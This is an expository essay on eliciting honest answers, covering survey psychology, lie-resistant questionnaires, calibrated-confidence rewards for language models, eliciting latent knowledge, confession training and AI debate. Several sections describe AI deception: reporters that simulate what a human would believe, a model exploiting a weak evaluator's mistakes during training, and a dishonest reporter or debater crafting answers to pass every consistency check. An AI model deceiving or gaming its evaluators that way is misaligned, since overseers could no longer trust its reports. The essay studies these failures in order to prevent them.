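In political surveys, people often have no settled opinion to report. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), Zaller and Feldman argued that most people hold partly conflicting considerations on a public issue and answer a survey question by averaging the ones that come to mind. Which ones come to mind depends on what they have recently thought about, including earlier questions in the survey.

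A resident who is asked whether the city should build flood barriers may think of her tax bill one month and of a neighbour's flooded basement the next. She can answer "no" and then "yes" without lying or learning anything new. On Zaller and Feldman's account, a questioner who wants a more stable answer would have to find out what considerations she holds and how they balance.

American Democrats and Republicans often answer factual questions about politics differently, each favouring their own party. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues tested whether the two sides really believe different things. Small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by more than half. When people could also earn a smaller sum for "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%. Bullock and colleagues concluded that much of the gap came from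 people cheering for their party. The effect of paying for "don't know" also suggests that many people had no firm belief and gave their party's answer, much as others with no firm belief report 50%.

In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior* (2021), Peterson and Iyengar concluded instead that most of the partisan disagreement was sincere. They also paid people for correct answers, but let them look for information first. The payments reduced the partisan gap only modestly, and people still chose sources that favoured their side.

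A smaller gap is hard to interpret, because payment can do more than discourage cheering. It may also lead people to think longer, to report what they expect the researcher to mark as correct, as an evaluation simulator would, or to look up the answer. *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs* describes an online survey on economic facts in which payment improved answers about public school spending but had no effect on answers about earnings. Simply encouraging people to use a search engine produced very similar results, so the people who were paid probably gave better answers about schools because they looked them up.

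### Making lies hard to compute

Limits on computation can help a questioner if lying takes more thought than honesty. In *Complex Questionnaires*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2014) imagine a questioner who wants to accept only scholars interested in at least two of law, economics and history. Every applicant wants to be accepted, and the questioner can't check their answers.

Suppose the questioner asks about each field directly. A dishonest applicant hasn't seen the list of acceptable answer sheets, but may notice patterns in it. For example, every sheet on the list with a "no" for one field has a "yes" for the other two. An applicant who can spot such patterns between answers will always produce an acceptable sheet.

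The questioner can instead ask whether applicants know three books, one on law and economics, one on law and history, and one on economics and history. Glazer and Rubinstein assume that scholars know a book exactly when they are interested in both its fields. An acceptable scholar will know exactly one of the books or all three. One answer no longer determines another, so the dishonest applicant has to guess among all eight possible answer sheets. Four are acceptable, so the lie works half the time.

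The questioner can do better by adding four questions, each about one acceptable combination of interests. If the applicant answers "yes" to one of these, the patterns determine all the other answers, and the sheet is acceptable. If the applicant answers "no" to all four, eight ways of answering the book questions still fit the patterns, but none is acceptable. Only 4 of the 12 sheets that fit the patterns succeed, so the lie works one time in three. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no questionnaire does better in this case.

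With more kinds of acceptable applicant, the questioner can make lying very unlikely to succeed. If there are 16 kinds, he can choose 20 yes-or-no questions so that no answer reveals another. At most 16 of the roughly one million possible answer sheets are acceptable, so a dishonest applicant has at most a 1 in 65,536 chance of success. Honest applicants only have to answer 20 questions about themselves.

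The questions must be chosen well, because adding one can make lying easier. In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, an extra question raises the liar's chance of success from 3/4 to 4/5. The result also depends on the liar studying the answer sheets without considering what the questioner wants. Someone who realises that the books stand for fields can pretend to be interested in law and economics, and answer every question as such a scholar would.

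Honest applicants must also give consistent answers. This is reasonable when the questions are about which books they know, but not when a student gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to three claims of which exactly one is true. Her probabilities add up to 1.2 instead of 1 because she hasn't finished her calculations, and a questioner who rejected inconsistent answers would reject her for that.

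Police interviewers and psychologists have also tried making interviews more demanding, in the hope that liars will struggle more than truth-tellers. They may ask people to tell a story in reverse order, do a second task at the same time, or answer questions that a liar is unlikely to have prepared for. *A Cognitive Approach to Lie Detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017) combined the results of 14 studies and reported that such methods correctly classified 71% of statements, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Levine, Blair and Carpenter disputed the 71% figure a year later, partly because the analysis mixed human observers' judgments with classifications by statistical methods.

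Verschuere and colleagues examined response times in another meta-analysis, *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (2018). People generally took longer to lie than to tell the truth, but adding a mental load did not widen the difference, because it slowed honest answers too. Telling a story backwards, unlike answering a question about a familiar book, is hard even for someone who remembers what happened.

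## Can training make an AI system report what it believes?

The developer of an AI system can change the system itself, whereas a questioner who pays people for honest reports has to take their goals as given. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many answers, a program or another model scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score works like a payment, so a developer can use a proper scoring rule as the training reward.

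A developer also wants the model to keep answering honestly after training, when no reward follows and the questions are new. Payment doesn't have to achieve this, because people are still rewarded for their answers. As Friedl and colleagues point out, an auctioneer who wants bidders to reveal what an object is worth to them must hand it to the winner.

### A scoring rule as the reward

Developers of reasoning models commonly give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a careful solution, and "I don't know" earns no more than a mistake. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model also state a confidence *q* in its answer. The reward is

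*o* − (*q* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model earns most by stating *q* = *p*, which gives it *p*² on average. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The scoring rule wouldn't be enough by itself, because without a reward for right answers, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. The student in the multiple-choice example had the same incentive, because the examiner gave her report four times as much weight as her answer. Giving the answer and the report equal weight removes this incentive.

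No choice of weights would work with the logarithmic rule. With equal weights, an honest model with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. With a larger reward for right answers, the same problem would still arise for answers that are less likely to be right, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

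Nothing about a question such as whether 8,051 is prime is random, so *p* needs explanation. Damani and colleagues note that once the model has given an answer, the objective chance that the answer is right is 0 or 1, but a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain. The reward therefore encourages a credence that depends on how much work the model has done, like the student's 0.49 after four divisions.

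Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model with about seven billion weights, on 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, and they removed one or both from two-thirds of the examples. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and its confidence in the answer. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

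| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for right answers got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong. Its calibration error was 0.37, the same as if it had reported complete certainty in every answer.

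The calibration error of 0.03 is impressive, but a model can be well calibrated even if its confidence is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones. If the trained model had stated 62% confidence on every HotpotQA question, its calibration error would have been about zero and its average quadratic loss would have been 0.24. Its actual loss was 0.21, only a little better. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one would have the higher confidence about 69% of the time, counting ties as half.

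Rewarding accurate confidence improved calibration much more than asking for an analysis of uncertainty did. The calibration error of the model rewarded only for right answers fell from 0.37 to 0.34 when it had to write such an analysis. The model with the combined reward had an error of 0.03 with the analysis and 0.09 without it, though skipping the analysis also shortened its output from 249 tokens to 113.

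### How well calibration carries over

On the six other datasets, which included trivia, science and school mathematics, the trained model's calibration error was about half the original model's but seven times its own error on HotpotQA. Its confidences were also less consistent with each other on new tasks. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to a question, the average confidences in the competing answers often added up to more than 1, like the student's 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

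Training on 15,000 mathematics problems produced a similar pattern. The combined reward gave a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 for the ordinary reward. Another version first learned from 500 analyses of uncertainty written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1. Its calibration errors were lower, at 0.08 and 0.18, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, below the original model's 47.8%.

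Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, also ask the model how confident it is that its reasoning is sound. They penalize any difference between its confidence in the answer and in the reasoning if the answer is right, and penalize confidence in the reasoning if the answer is wrong. They trained three models on mathematics problems and compared their method with the ordinary reward and with that of Damani and colleagues. The table gives accuracy and calibration error, averaged over six datasets of other kinds of question.

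| Model | Right answers only | Reward of Damani and colleagues | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6%, error 0.50 | 46.0%, error 0.20 | 47.3%, error 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2%, error 0.48 | 51.0%, error 0.22 | 51.6%, error 0.17 |
| Llama-8B (trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs) | 40.5%, error 0.53 | 42.1%, error 0.28 | 43.3%, error 0.19 |

In theory, rewarding accurate confidence does not reduce a model's accuracy if the model maximises the reward perfectly. But in Lee and Lee's tests, the Llama model solved 59.5% of mathematics problems after ordinary training, 52.1% with the reward of Damani and colleagues, and 56.7% with RL-ARC.

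Some of RL-ARC's advantage may come from a reward that favours understating confidence. Suppose every term in the reward has the same weight and the answer has an even chance of being right. A model that states 50% confidence in both its answer and its reasoning receives an average reward of 0.125. If it states 40% for the answer and 20% for the reasoning, it receives 0.20. Understating confidence may usefully offset overconfidence on unfamiliar questions, but the combined reward is no longer proper, so even a perfectly trained model wouldn't state its actual credence.

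Models can also fail to learn a good range of confidences. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models mostly state the same few confidence values for right and wrong answers, even when training rewards calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how the training algorithm may contribute. The algorithm samples several responses to each question and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. A model that never writes "40%" therefore never receives a reward for it. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proposes calculating the confidence from the model's output probabilities, so that training can adjust it directly.

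*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trains a model's answer and its stated confidence with separate signals. The penalty on the confidence is its absolute distance from a target, which is a weighted average of the share of sampled answers that were right and whether this answer was right (1 or 0). Suppose the two parts have equal weight and the model answers a question correctly in 70% of its attempts. The target is then 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. If the model can't tell which attempts succeeded, it minimizes its expected penalty by stating the more common target, 85%, although its answer has a 70% chance of being right.

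### The diamond in the vault

All these rewards require someone to know the right answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider questions whose answers the trainer cannot check. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. The system then looks for actions whose predicted video people would approve of.

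Some actions might produce a reassuring video because they let a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To predict this video, the predictor must in some way represent the trick, but people who watch the video see only a diamond.

The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on simple scenarios in which people can tell what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly when people can't.

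They want the reporter to be a direct translator. The predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while people would describe the diamond as "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" or "out of the country". A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's representation and converts its position into one of these descriptions.

Training could instead produce a human simulator, a reporter that takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and computes what a person would conclude from them. It reports that the diamond is safe whenever the video would convince a person that it is.

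The training labels are people's judgements of videos. Both reporters match the labels where those judgements are correct, so they score equally well. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them. The reporters also differ on the hidden theft, but the developers cannot include that case in the training data because they don't know the right label.

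Better labels can rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary human observer, but not one that simulates an unusually thorough observer. For example, a person who tampers with the camera can label the resulting video correctly even if it would fool other people. A reporter could still match these labels in training by simulating an observer who considers every trick a person might invent, and it would then miss tampering that exploits physics unknown to people.

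Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that training on easy questions will produce an honest reporter. But they reject any method if they can describe a way it might fail, because they worry that a method that works on today's systems could fail on more capable ones. Their counterexamples therefore show how a method could fail, but not how likely it is to fail.

### Making simulation cost more than honesty

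If both reporters get the same score, training might still favour the one that is simpler or needs less computation. Christiano and colleagues look for penalties that would count more heavily against human simulation.

A penalty on complexity can favor a translator over a human simulator, but only until the predictor becomes complex enough that simulating a person is simpler. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while a translator needs only a way to find each human concept in the predictor. But the human model has a fixed size, and the predictor can keep growing. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, a translator may need a very complicated rule even to count the people in a room.

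A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness. If a predictor has 10¹³ variables, a translator might have to examine many of them to answer one question, while the computation needed to simulate a person stays the same. The translator does have the advantage that it can use conclusions the predictor has already reached, whereas the simulator has to draw its own from the video.

This advantage can be enormous. Suppose a machine in the vault multiplies two 300-digit prime numbers and displays only the product. The trainers chose the primes, so they know them, and the predictor has tracked them inside the machine. When asked for the primes, a translator can look them up in the predictor. A reporter that works only from the display has to factor a number of about 600 digits, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

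But such questions don't guarantee honesty about the diamond. Training might produce a reporter that looks up the primes and simulates people on everything else. The questions also don't help if the predictor hasn't tracked the primes, because then neither reporter can answer them. For the time penalty to work, the training data must contain many problems that the predictor has solved and that take a lot of computation to solve again from the video, and honest translation must be the way to answer all the questions with the least computation. Christiano and colleagues regard this as an open possibility.

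They also consider penalising a reporter for waiting until the predictor has finished. A human simulator seems to need the complete video, while a translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. But a thief could first make the camera permanently show a safe diamond, and only later decide whether to steal it. The predictor could then work out what people will believe before it works out what happens to the diamond, so a reporter could answer early by saying "safe" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so.

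Another proposal penalises reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator depends on the details of one predictor, while a human simulator can work with any predictor that produces videos. But a dishonest reporter can avoid the penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it isn't. This check adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description. Even a very large predictor can have one, such as a physics simulation that may apply a few laws to a huge number of atoms.

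Developers could also compare the reporter's answers across scenarios. If the reporter mentions tampering that a person could see, but not tampering in an almost identical case where the evidence is hidden, it is probably simulating a person. Like Glazer and Rubinstein's questionnaires, these comparisons are meant to make a consistent lie hard to compute. A dishonest reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across a vast number of scenarios, which might take more work than answering honestly.

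The counterexample is a reporter that constructs its answers to pass every check a person could apply. The computation this takes may depend mainly on how people reason and hardly at all on the size of the predictor. For a large enough predictor, consistent deception could then take less computation than translating the predictor's internal state into honest answers. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check may still favour honesty.

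### When training cannot tell the two apart

Friedl and colleagues prove theorems about this problem. They represent the world as a network of variables linked by cause and effect, with the evaluator as one of the variables. The agent earns a reward when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. They call an agent robustly capable if its answers maximise the expected reward in every circumstance they consider.

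Their first result is that if evaluators make learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth.

Suppose an AI system checks computer code and is rewarded when software engineers judge its answer to be right. The engineers overlook nine out of ten errors in how programs handle leap years. A system that finds such an error is rewarded 90% of the time if it calls the code correct and 10% of the time if it calls it incorrect, so a system that maximizes its reward says "correct". Random mistakes by the engineers don't have this effect. If they misjudge 5% of programs at random, an honest system that knows the truth is still rewarded 95% of the time and can't do better.

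In the second theorem, the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare two goals, giving the most probable answer and matching the evaluator. The same answers are optimal for both goals throughout training, so an agent with the second goal performs perfectly in training but gives dishonest answers once the evaluator starts to make mistakes.

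The theorem shows that such training doesn't guarantee honesty, not that dishonesty is likely. It also covers only indifferent strategies. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. A training algorithm that is reliably biased towards simple or fast solutions might not be indifferent. In their abstract, they claim more broadly that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty.

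Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. Christiano and colleagues worry that, on the contrary, nothing in the predictor may correspond neatly to "diamond". Shared concepts should make honest answers easier to obtain, but the theorem shows that the risk remains even with them.

Friedl and colleagues set aside differences in computing power, whose effect is less clear. A bounded agent might need too much computation to simulate the evaluator, or too much to work out the truth. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a penalty on computation can favour honesty.

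Developers can still look for a training method that favours honest agents over equally successful simulators. They can also help the evaluator make fewer mistakes after training by giving it better instruments or having other AI systems debate the answer. Finally, they can use evidence from inside the system, such as its activations, as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest testing such methods on models whose hidden knowledge is already known.

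### Rewarding a confession separately

Developers can also ask a model to report what it did, without letting the report affect the reward for its main answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes such an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model. After answering, the model receives a request for a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, so admitting a violation can raise the confession's reward without lowering the answer's.

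In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after an 11-word opening sentence and added similar labels to the other sentences. It wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, so the share of violations it failed to confess to depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if the model broke them half the time, and 44% if it broke them a tenth of the time. OpenAI attributes almost all the failures to confess to confusion, as when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Training for honesty can't help with those, because a model can report only the mistakes it recognises.

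OpenAI also tested training with an evaluator that is easy to fool, using a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. In its main answers, the model being trained increasingly exploited the evaluator's mistakes, so the answers' scores rose while their true accuracy fell. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its violations.

This result is encouraging because a learnable mistake in the confession evaluator would give a fully capable model an incentive to deceive it. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account, supported by evidence, is usually easier to produce than a false one that convinces the evaluator. This assumption about computation may not hold for a more capable model. The evaluator can also check a confession about word counts against the letter, whereas nothing in the video would reveal a false report about the diamond.

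OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used limited computation and data. Confessions don't prevent misbehaviour, but they can help developers notice it. They worked even when the model wrote no reasoning before its main answer, so they don't seem to depend on a readable chain of thought.

In confession training, the same weights produce both the answer and the confession, so training one could affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training an adapter to produce the honest report. The adapter is a small set of additional weights that developers switch off while the model writes its main answer, so training it can't change how the model behaves when it is off.

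*Split Personality Training* also describes earlier work on self-report fine-tuning, in which researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. In adversarial tests, the trained models also admitted to hidden objectives that conflicted with their developers' aims. Honesty on easy questions can therefore extend to harder ones, at least when the researchers already know the objective and can tell whether a confession is true.

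## Can a questioner check an answerer who computes more?

Training for honesty works best on questions whose answers somebody can check. A questioner with less computing power than the answerer can't work out the answer herself and compare, but she may still be able to test the answer she is given. Weather forecasting is a simple case, because everyone can see how the weather turns out and only the forecaster's knowledge is in doubt.

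Suppose a forecaster states a probability of rain every evening to a questioner who knows no meteorology and sees only the forecasts and the weather. The questioner could test calibration by checking whether it rained on about 70% of the days for which the forecaster said 70%. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass in the long run. But Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass too, by choosing forecasts at random in a suitable way.

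The forecaster needs the randomness because a fixed rule is predictable. For any fixed rule, there is a sequence of weather in which it rains on every day the rule gives less than 50% and on no other day. If the forecaster draws her forecasts at random, no sequence can match her choices in this way.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that the problem extends well beyond calibration. If a test ends after a fixed number of days and gives a forecaster who announces the true probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are, then some randomized forecasting method also has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the weather turns out to be.

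His proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If she knew the odds with which nature picks each sequence, she could announce the resulting probabilities and pass 95% of the time. By the minimax theorem of game theory, she can do as well without knowing those odds, as long as she may randomise her forecasts.

### When bluffing takes too much computation

Sandroni's forecaster may need enormous computing power. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) shows that for any limit on forecasters' running time, there is a test that no uninformed forecaster within the limit can be sure of passing. That test takes longer to run than the forecasts do, so it is little use to a questioner who computes less than the answerer, but the paper's second test is fast.

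If wet days are written as 1 and dry days as 0, weather can spell out a number followed by its prime factors. In binary, 8,051 takes 13 digits and its factors, 97 and 83, take seven each, so all three fit in 27 days. The forecaster fails only if the weather spells out a number with its correct prime factors and she, after seeing the number, gave the days that spell the factors a combined probability below, say, 5%.

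A forecaster fails the test if the weather encodes a number followed by its prime factors and she gave the days encoding the factors a probability below 5%. An informed forecaster rarely fails, because she gives those days less than 5% only when they really are that unlikely. If the factors take 14 days to encode, someone who says 50% every day gives them a probability of 1 in 16,384 and fails if they occur. To pass on every sequence, an uninformed forecaster would have to give the right factors at least 5% whichever number came first. Anyone could then factor a number by presenting it to her as weather and using her forecasts to sample the days that follow, since at least about one sample in 20 would give the factors. Nobody knows how to factor 600-digit numbers this way, but the questioner can check an answer by multiplying the factors and confirming that they are prime.

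Real weather doesn't encode factorizations, so almost any charlatan would pass this test. The test shows that Sandroni's result depends on unlimited computation, but it isn't a practical way to test forecasters. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes another way to avoid his theorem, Feinberg and Stewart's method of testing several experts together. If one expert says 70% and another says 30% on the same days, the share of those days with rain can't match both.

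### Catching a lie with random questions

A questioner can learn more by asking questions than by watching. In an interactive proof, a questioner with limited computing power exchanges messages with an answerer whose power is unlimited. An honest answerer can convince her of a true claim, and a dishonest one has only a small chance of convincing her of a false one.

The earlier formula, "(A or B) and (B or C)", is true under five of its eight assignments. Unlike a rational proof, an interactive proof of this count has to work even if the answerer doesn't care about money.

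The questioner first writes 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression *b* + *ac* − *abc* then equals 1 for each assignment that makes the formula true and 0 for the others, so the claim is that its values over the eight assignments add up to 5. She tests this claim by replacing variables with numbers other than 0 and 1.

1. The answerer leaves *a* open, adds up the expression over the four choices of *b* and *c*, and sends the result, *a* + 2. The questioner puts in 0 and 1, gets 2 and 3, and confirms that they add up to 5.
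2. She picks a number from 0 to 99 at random, say 10, and puts it in place of *a*. The answerer's line gives 12, so it must now show that the expression with *a* = 10 adds up to 12 over the choices of *b* and *c*.
3. The answerer leaves *b* open and sends 10 − 8*b*. The values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 2, which add up to 12. She picks 3 for *b*, and the line gives −14.
4. The answerer sends 3 − 20*c*. The values are 3 and −17, which add up to −14. She picks 7 for *c*, and the line gives −137.
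5. She works out *b* + *ac* − *abc* for 10, 3 and 7 herself. It is 3 + 70 − 210 = −137, so she accepts the count.

Suppose the answerer falsely claims the count is six. It must send a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, such as 2*a* + 2. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line differs from the true one on at least 99 of the questioner's 100 possible numbers. At 10, the false line gives 22 instead of 12, so the answerer has to defend a new false sum. It escapes detection only if she picks the crossing point in one of the three rounds, a chance of at most 3%. She must keep each number secret until the answerer has sent its line, because otherwise it could choose a line that crosses the true one at that number.

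For 100 letters, the questioner needs about 100 rounds instead of checking some 10³⁰ assignments. In general, the lines become curves, which can cross more often, so the questioner picks from a larger range. Building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, Shamir extended such proofs to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. To always pass Fortnow and Vohra's last test, an uninformed forecaster would have to be able to play the answerer in these proofs.

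Only the questioner saves work. If the answerer computed its honest first line by direct addition, it would have to add about 10³⁰ terms.

### Two answerers before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Each system gets a reward for winning, so it has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

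Chess shows why debate might help a weak judge. She can't search the immense number of possible games to prove that White can force a win. In a debate over that claim, one system plays White, the other plays Black, and she watches a single game. If White can force a win and both play perfectly, White wins, and the judge only needs to know the rules. In the idealised theory, a judge with limited time who watches perfect debaters can settle any PSPACE question.

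*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large change to a computer program. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one call to a software library. The programmer cites the library's documentation, but the reviewer replies that the company is running a different version. The judge can settle that by looking up the version, without reading the rest of the program.

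Debate works only if the honest debater can find the weak step. The original theory guarantees this by assuming both debaters have unlimited computing power. The 2018 proposal's only experiment used images of handwritten digits, so it did not test whether debate would work in ordinary language.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they had no remedy for this.

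Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which one. He picks a range, Alice divides it into smaller ones, and he has to guess again. He will almost certainly challenge a true claim in the end, and the judge will see Alice defend it successfully.

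In this example the judge could run the primality test herself. The problem is serious when only the debaters have good grounds for rejecting the conclusion and the judge can't assess those grounds. If she accepts arguments in which nobody can point to an error, Alice wins, but if she rejects them, she also rejects long arguments that are sound.

### Writing out every step

One remedy is to make Alice write out the whole argument. In the protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the question comes with instructions that someone could follow one step at a time. Some steps call for human judgement, such as "Is this paragraph misleading?" People may disagree about these, so each has a probability of "yes" instead of a fixed answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out the procedure.

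1. Alice states the probability of "yes" for the next step, given the results of the earlier steps it depends on.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number. The two numbers together decide, using Alice's probability, which result they carry forward, so neither can steer it.
3. Bob may stop the debate and say that Alice's latest probability is wrong. The judge then samples human judgements on that step alone, and Alice loses if her figure is too far off.
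4. If Bob never objects, the result of the last step is the verdict.

If the right verdict is "yes", an honest Alice wins at least two-thirds of the time, whatever Bob does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the number of steps the honest side needs is at most a fixed power of the problem's size, even against an opponent that computes exponentially longer. Alice can't hide a flaw, because Bob can check every step she writes down.

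The guarantee assumes that small errors in the individual probabilities have a limited effect on the verdict. If no step is off by more than *δ*, the probability of a final "yes" must change by at most *K* times *δ*. Without this assumption, Alice could change the verdict through many errors, each too small for the judge to detect. Even with *K* = 1, the judge following the protocol's formula looks for an error of 1/600 and collects about 20 million samples for the one disputed step. Nobody could run a human panel this way, but the theorem is about how the work grows with the size of the problem.

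Another difficulty is that a computation that is short for an AI system can become far too long when someone expands it into steps that people can judge, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out. In the software example, the programmer would have to document every piece of code so thoroughly that the documentation already answered any plausible objection.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

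Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, keeps the argument short and gives Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each part. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They split that part in turn, and continue until they reach something a person can judge.

After each split, Alice earns a reward if Bob's probability for a claim differs from what his probabilities for its parts imply and she correctly named the direction of his error. If she named the wrong direction, she loses the same amount. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities for the parts.

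Suppose Alice divides the possible smaller factors of the 600-digit number into four ranges, and neither debater has any idea which one contains the factor. Bob says that the number has no chance of being prime, and gives a probability of 75% to each of the four claims "no factor in this range". These figures are consistent, since exactly one of the four claims is false. If someone settled one of the claims immediately and Alice had said that 75% was too low, she would gain 0.25 three times out of four and lose 0.75 once, for an average of zero, so Bob wins the debate without finding the factor.

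Bob resembles Sandroni's forecaster, who passes tests without knowing what will happen. This ability is useful here because Bob's probabilities only have to pass the tests that Alice can carry out. On average, she must be unable to distinguish answers drawn from his probabilities from the true answers. The proof that Bob can meet this requirement adapts an idea from *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), which compares such tests with Sandroni's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he needs only moderately more computation than Alice, provided that she splits each claim into few parts. The bound on his computation includes the factor 2^(3*q*) for *q* parts, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

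The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that requires the true answers. It shows that a good estimator of modest size exists, but developers have to find one by training. The guarantee also applies to average rewards over many questions, so the judge may reach the wrong verdict on a particular question.

### What stability asks of an argument

An honest Alice can be sure of a positive average reward only if she can answer every part correctly and her argument is stable, meaning that if each part has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most *ρ* times *ε*. The guarantee is stronger when *ρ* is smaller.

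Suppose 8 out of 12 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority do. The majority disappears if two of those eight are wrong. If each of the eight has a 25% chance of being wrong, the worst case is that exactly two are always wrong, though which two varies. The majority then has a 100% chance of disappearing, four times each study's chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is 4. It stays at 4 for any larger set of studies with the same two-to-one split.

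Now suppose Alice's argument is a chain of 12 steps, and the conclusion depends on every one. If each step has a 1 in 12 chance of being wrong, exactly one step might always be wrong, so *ρ* is 12, the worst possible value for 12 parts. Bob can exploit this by calling a true conclusion false while giving each step a probability of 11/12. His estimates for the steps are only slightly wrong, so Alice earns little by challenging any of them. Her guaranteed reward also shrinks with every level of splitting. With five levels, developers would need on the order of 1,000 debates (4⁵) to get a useful training signal when *ρ* is 4, and 250,000 (12⁵) when it is 12.

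Stability therefore suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence, none of them essential, as in much of empirical science and law. It doesn't suit mathematical proofs, because one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate the rest. If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true claim, she loses, because the protocol can't distinguish her from someone using unstable arguments to defend a false claim. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how the paper defined stability, and three researchers who later joined as authors corrected the error.

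### Experiments with human and model judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. The gains were small or absent when everyone had the same information. Some of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting evidence rather than exposing errors.

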